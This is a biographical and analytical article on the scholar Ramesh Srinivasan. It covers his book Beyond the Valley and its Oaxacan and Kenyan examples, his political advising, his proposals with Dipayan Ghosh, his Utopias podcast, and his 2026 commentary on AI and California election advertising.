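By 2019 Srinivasan was writing about the technology industry as a whole. *Beyond the Valley* argues that Silicon Valley's companies have deepened inequality, weakened workers' rights and turned personal data into a product. He wants governments to regulate them and more technology to be in the hands of cooperatives and local communities. Much of the book describes people who are already building alternatives, from Detroit to Kenya.

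His most detailed example is a mobile phone network in the mountains of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. Commercial companies had long declined to invest in the region's small, remote villages. In 2012 a group of indigenous leaders, hackers and activists began what became Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), or Indigenous Community Telecommunications. One of the organisations behind it was Rhizomatica, a non-profit that Srinivasan and Fish had thanked in *After the Internet*.

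A village joins when its assembly, where residents settle common business, decides to. The community buys and owns the equipment, including the tower, and chooses people to run the service. TIC gives technical and legal help. Srinivasan connects this with *comunalidad*, an Oaxacan philosophy of collective life in which people owe work and service to their village. He visited several of the villages, including Santa María Yaviche in the Sierra Juárez.

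He writes that residents can call one another "for a fraction of the normal, commercial price". In the network's early years they paid about 40 pesos a month (two or three US dollars at the time) for calls and texts within the network. Part of the fee stayed in the village and the rest went to TIC. The network can charge so little because it has no shareholders to pay and villagers do much of the work.

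At the time of the book, TIC served over sixty communities, and Srinivasan describes it as one of the largest community-owned mobile networks. Biographies of him still repeat the figure, which may no longer be current.

TIC is strong evidence that villages can run a phone service where companies see no profit, but weaker evidence that they can do without companies and governments. The state controls the radio spectrum, so TIC needed a licence from the federal regulator, which it received in 2016. Calls to the rest of the world still pass through other firms' networks. The towers also use GSM, an older standard that handles calls and texts well but is poor for mobile internet. If a company offers a faster service, villagers may have to choose between the network they own and one fast enough for video.

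Srinivasan returned to the subject with the media scholar Lisa Parks and D. Aragon in "Digital Empowerment for Whom?", a study of low-income rural communities in Mexico and Tanzania that his CV dates to 2021. It analyses "network sovereignty", a term the information scholar Marisa Duarte had used for Native American tribes' control of their own internet infrastructure. The "for whom" in the title matters because even when a village owns its tower, residents who cannot afford a phone gain little from cheap calls, and those with no voice in the assembly have little control over the network. The Tanzanian cases are also important because Oaxaca's villages are unusual in having had strong assemblies long before they had mobile phones. A network on the same model might struggle in a place without such assemblies.

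The book's Kenyan example is M-PESA, a service for sending money by mobile phone. A customer gives cash to a local agent, who credits it to the customer's phone account, and the customer can then send it on by text message. Srinivasan presents M-PESA as innovation from the global South that meets local needs. It did meet a need, because many Kenyans had a phone but no bank account. But Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched it in 2007, and Vodafone, a British company that owned part of Safaricom, had developed it with help from the British government. M-PESA is therefore an awkward example to set beside a village-owned tower. It suggests that a large company can serve poor people well if it designs for the way they live, which is a milder conclusion than the book's general case against corporate technology.

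The two examples also show how hard it is to combine local control with scale. M-PESA reached millions of people through a company's network, while TIC reached dozens of villages, one assembly at a time. The book addresses this difficulty by also calling for regulation, rather than relying on cooperatives alone to replace the big platforms.

According to Srinivasan's CV, *Beyond the Valley* was MIT Press's top-selling book at the time of its release, and *Forbes* named it one of the ten best technology books of 2019. Elsewhere the CV calls it "a top 10 book of the year", omitting that the list covered only technology books. The CV also mentions good reviews in *Times Higher Education*, *Harvard Business Review* and *Engineering and Technology*, though it would be unlikely to mention bad ones. The book clearly reached readers whom his academic articles had not. He promoted it widely that autumn,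 with events at New York University and the City Lights bookshop in San Francisco, and one with Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms.

It was still his most recent book in 2025. His CV, from about 2024, lists another, *Glimpses of Utopia*, as "in preparation" for a major press, with the arrangement still "under discussion", so he does not seem to have had a contract then. The 2020 book of the same title by the Australian writer Jess Scully is a separate work.

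## Political adviser, commentator and podcast host

During the 2020 presidential election, Srinivasan had a chance to take the ideas of *Beyond the Valley* into politics. He was a surrogate (someone who speaks publicly for a candidate) for Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator seeking the Democratic nomination. Royer (2024) calls him a "campaign surrogate" in *Q&A*, an interview for the Daily Bruin. Srinivasan's CV is less specific, listing the Sanders campaign among many that he "informally advised or supported".

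Surrogates often do not help write policy, so the role does not show that Srinivasan shaped Sanders's proposals. The proposal closest to his work is Sanders's December 2019 plan to spend $150 billion on internet networks run by towns, states and cooperatives. The village phone network in Oaxaca is the kind of project it would have paid for. But American cities such as Chattanooga had been running their own networks for years, so Sanders could easily have got the idea elsewhere. Sanders left the race in April 2020.

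In January 2020, a few weeks before the first votes, Srinivasan called for a digital bill of rights in a *Guardian* article. The name comes from the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, which limit what the government may do to citizens. A digital version would mainly have to limit companies, so Congress would need to pass it as an ordinary law.

The idea was already familiar in the campaign. Ro Khanna, a co-chair of Sanders's campaign who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, had published a list of ten internet rights in October 2018. Under his proposals, companies would need people's permission before collecting their data, and users could take their data to a rival service. California's new privacy law, which took effect in the same month as the *Guardian* article, was weaker on permission. It let residents tell a company to stop selling their data, but they had to find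 out about the sale and object.

### Proposals with Dipayan Ghosh

Srinivasan developed these ideas with Dipayan Ghosh, who had advised the Obama White House on technology and then worked on privacy policy at Facebook. Their first joint paper, "The Future of Platform Power" (2021), appeared in the *Journal of Democracy*. It was one of several replies to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who worried most about the power of large platforms over political debate. Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent software that would choose what a platform's users see. A user might have a newspaper or a church rank their feed, for example. Ghosh and Srinivasan wanted the government to regulate the companies directly. They returned to the subject in "A New Social Contract for Technology" (2022), in the journal *Policy and Internet*.

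Their proposals include privacy by default, under which a company collects only the data a service needs unless the user agrees to more. Defaults matter because most people never change their settings. In April 2021, Apple began making iPhone apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, and Facebook's parent company expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 as a result. Privacy by default is probably the strongest of the proposals because it reduces the supply of data that targeted advertising depends on.

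Ghosh and Srinivasan also want companies to be open about the algorithms that determine what people see, which is harder to do well. Twitter published much of its recommendation code in 2023, but outsiders could learn only a limited amount from it because the ranking also depended on data the company kept private. The European Union's Digital Services Act is more promising because it gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms.

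They also want stricter enforcement of antitrust law, the law against monopolies. American courts have since issued mixed rulings. In August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. In November 2025 another judge rejected the government's case against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because competitors such as TikTok had grown so much. The government had filed that case almost five years earlier, and the market had changed a great deal by the time the court ruled.

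The proposal to pay people for their data is the easiest to attack, because one person's data is worth very little. Facebook made a profit of about $29 billion in 2020 and had about 2.8 billion monthly users, so giving away all of that profit would have paid the average user roughly $10 for the year. Payment could also make privacy worse, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2020. The people who most need money would be the most likely to sell their data, leaving privacy to those who can afford to refuse.

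Ghosh and Srinivasan also propose digital cooperatives, which are a partial answer. A cooperative belongs to the people who use it or work for it. If thousands of people pooled their data in one, it could bargain for them and refuse some uses altogether, which no single user can do. The $10 would not grow much, but members would have more control, which is the better reason to have a cooperative.

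Payment makes more sense for people whose work AI companies use to train their models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies it had downloaded. Negotiating over a book is far more worthwhile than negotiating over a year of one person's clicks, and the book's author is easy to identify.

### Advisory roles

Srinivasan's advisory work ranges from formal posts to what may have been a few conversations. The clearest cases are those for which his CV gives an organisation, a position and a starting date:

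| Organisation | What it is | Position | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Signals | A project on healthier online public spaces, led by Eli Pariser | Advisory committee member | 2019 |
| Digital Civil Society Lab | A research centre at Stanford | Affiliate | 2019 |
| IDEO | A design company | Adviser on its "Designing for Community" initiative | 2022 |
| One Project | A non-profit that works on new forms of democracy and economic life | Adviser | 2022 |
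| Digital Democracy | A non-profit that builds technology with indigenous communities | Board member | 2023 |

Digital Democracy is the closest to his own research. Elsewhere the CV mentions New Public, which is the later name of Civic Signals.

In a longer list in his CV, Srinivasan names about two dozen people and bodies that he says he has "informally advised or supported initiatives related to", from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He doesn't specify how much he did for each. The list also includes a 2024 committee for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign that was still "in discussion".

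Some of these roles were probably less important than they sound. The "Biden/Harris Innovation Policy Committee" of 2020 had roughly 700 volunteers, so membership alone is little evidence of influence. The "United Nations Council on AI-Safety" is not the usual name of any UN body. Srinivasan may mean the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN set up in 2023, but he was not one of its 39 members.

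Khanna is the easiest person on the list to check. According to the CV, the congressman cites Srinivasan's work "extensively", including in a recent book. The book must be *Dignity in a Digital Age* (2022), whose notes anyone can read. Citations would show that Khanna had read Srinivasan's work and found it useful, but not that he took Srinivasan's advice on a bill.

Srinivasan also appears to know several of the others on the list. In April 2022 he took part in a UCLA event with two of them, Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents, and Jeff Orlowski-Yang, who directed the film *The Social Dilemma*. He calls another, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, a friend. The list is more useful as a guide to the people he knows than as a record of policies he influenced.

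### The Utopias podcast

Many people from those circles have been guests on Utopias, the podcast that Srinivasan created and hosts. His CV dates its launch to mid-October 2023, but the podcast's feed has an introduction dated 20 February 2024 and the first full episode two days later. The February date is right, since Royer's March 2024 interview also puts the launch in the previous month.

The October date may have been a target that Srinivasan missed, because he had started recording long before. He interviewed Peter Bloom, the founder of Rhizomatica, and Erick Huerta, its policy coordinator, on 6 July 2023, but did not release the interview until episode 26. Rhizomatica helped set up the Oaxacan phone network. Bloom and Srinivasan also co-wrote the essay "Tech Barons Dream of a Better World – Without the Rest of Us".

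Srinivasan complains in *Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan* that "alarmism and crisis branding sells" and promises to celebrate "dreamers" instead. The title is surprising because his first book was praised as a corrective to utopian ideas about the internet. He told Royer that he means utopia as a vision of life that people could bring about, "not as a pipe dream". He especially wants undergraduates to hear this. He thinks much scholarship exposes injustice well but leaves students asking what they can do about it, and many become fatalistic.

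He also seems to have softened on the "global village", an idea he rejected in his first book. In 2024 he told Royer that the internet was the best technology ever made for bridging distance and should be able to produce a village that "truly represents the whole globe". He still blames companies for its failure to do so, but he now treats the village as worth building.

Most episodes are long interviews. Those with the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, Zuckerman and the China commentator Kaiser Kuo each last between 69 and 76 minutes. UCLA students help make the show, and one of them, Tulin Chang Maltepe, co-hosted the Kuo interview. Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, argues that the big platforms have replaced capitalism with a kind of feudalism. His second appearance on the show is a 21-minute recording of a public conversation at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference,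 in February 2026. An editor from CNN Arabic moderated.

By 20 April 2026 the podcast had reached episode 30, averaging a little over one episode a month. Episodes often come out long after they are recorded. Srinivasan recorded the Rushkoff interview in June 2025 and released it ten months later, and the Zuckerman interview took nearly eleven months. The delay matters little for a conversation about what makes a good life, but it is a drawback for one about AI, because a model can go out of date in less time.

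The guests range from monks to the punk singer Kathleen Hanna, Srinivasan says in UCLA's *Ramesh Srinivasan Explores “Utopias”*, an interview from the time of the launch. He is "very agnostic" about whom he invites, he says, as long as they have the right spirit and do not feed distrust. Khanna has been a guest, and so have two well-known writers on AI, Sayash Kapoor and Daron Acemoglu. Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, about AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise. Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, argues that new technology makes most people richer only when workers and citizens are strong enough to demand a share.

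Srinivasan's interview with his first guest, the philosopher Cornel West, shows how he likes to interview people. West was running for president as an independent at the time, but Srinivasan says they "barely touch on politics". He was more interested in West's idea of a good life. This suits a show about ideals, and Srinivasan told UCLA that a student's father and grandfather, neither of whom has a firm political allegiance, had liked the episode. But a presidential candidate should also face questions about what he would do in office and whom his campaign might help to elect.

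The choice of guests similarly limits the podcast's discussion of AI. Kapoor, Acemoglu, Rushkoff and Varoufakis disagree about a good deal, but like Srinivasan, all four distrust what the technology industry says about itself. Another guest, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, takes the industry's forecasts more seriously. An engineer from a leading AI company would challenge Srinivasan's views more than most of these guests can.

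### Broadcast and press commentary

Srinivasan also speaks about technology on other people's programmes. His CV describes him as a "frequent host/commentator" for Al Jazeera English, an international news channel funded by the government of Qatar, and The Young Turks, a left-wing American online news show. UCLA says that he appears often on The Young Turks, the American networks NPR, MSNBC and CNN, and the BBC, but university biographies usually rely on information supplied by the professor.

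The CV's list of newspapers and broadcasters is harder to interpret because it combines outlets that he has "either written for or had his work featured by". A programme on the list may have quoted him only once. He wrote the *Guardian* article himself, but in his two appearances in the California press in the autumn of 2026, reporters had consulted him as an expert.

The two outlets he stresses reach different people. Viewers of The Young Turks probably already agree with him that large technology companies have too much power, so he is more likely to give them arguments than to change their minds. Al Jazeera English has an audience across Africa, Asia and the Middle East, where many of the people he writes about live. It is a sensible place for him to speak, since he complains that the West dominates the conversation about technology.

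### AI and elections in 2026

He has come to talk more about AI. He spoke at a UCLA meeting on ChatGPT in February 2023 and at a University of California congress on AI a year later. He criticizes AI mostly for the same reasons he already criticized social media. He told UCLA that private systems "written by and for elites" now come between people and almost everything they do, and he told Royer that companies turn people's lives into data with hardly any accountability.

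In October 2026 he applied this to a fight over Proposition 40, a California ballot measure to tax billionaires, in which campaigns were paying social media influencers to take sides. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that personalised feeds, AI and targeted messages can show voters such different information that they no longer have a common understanding of the issue, according to UCLA's summary, *California’s billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters*. He had made a similar point in his research on community radio in Bolivia.

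Personalised feeds clearly differ from one another, but it is less clear how much harm they do. During the 2020 election Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds. After three months the users had seen different material, but they were no less polarised and knew no more about politics. In a 2025 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down people's feeds. Within ten days, those who saw fewer of these posts felt slightly warmer towards their opponents. What a feed promotes may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm sorts it. The two studies give more support to Srinivasan's complaint that feeds reward outrage than to his complaint about personalisation.

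A month later the news site CalMatters asked him about AI in campaign advertising. In *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters*, Amos (2026) cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. American campaigns had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October, and Republican groups were behind about 80 per cent of the messages. Many of the advertisements were jokes, such as those showing Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who lost the race for governor, fighting as a gladiator. Others looked more believable. A leaflet for a school board election near San Diego showed a male candidate behind a desk and his female opponent, who called the leaflet sexist, at a bake sale that never happened.

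Srinivasan agreed that such images were spreading and said that the president had put out plenty of them. But he was less worried about "AI slop", or low-quality machine-made content, than about the use of AI to make and promote something close to propaganda. In UCLA's summary of the interview, *How AI is reshaping California election advertising*, he mainly calls for more oversight of social media platforms and AI companies. He is especially concerned about how they collect personal data and use it to tailor content to each voter.

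He is right that the joke advertisements are the lesser problem, since nobody believes that Pratt is Batman. But tailored messages may not be as persuasive as he fears. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write political messages for more than 8,000 people. Some messages were tailored to the reader's age, politics and other details, and others were not. Both kinds changed people's minds, but the tailored ones worked no better. Newer models may tailor messages better. Even if tailoring persuades no more people, it can still damage a campaign, because opponents and reporters cannot answer messages they never see.

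Oversight of the data may also be easier to defend in court than a ban on fake images. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made large platforms block deceptive AI content about elections. Limits on the use of data also face legal risks. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing. Privacy by default, which he had proposed with Ghosh, avoids some of this difficulty because it acts before companies collect the data a campaign would need to aim a message at a voter's fears.
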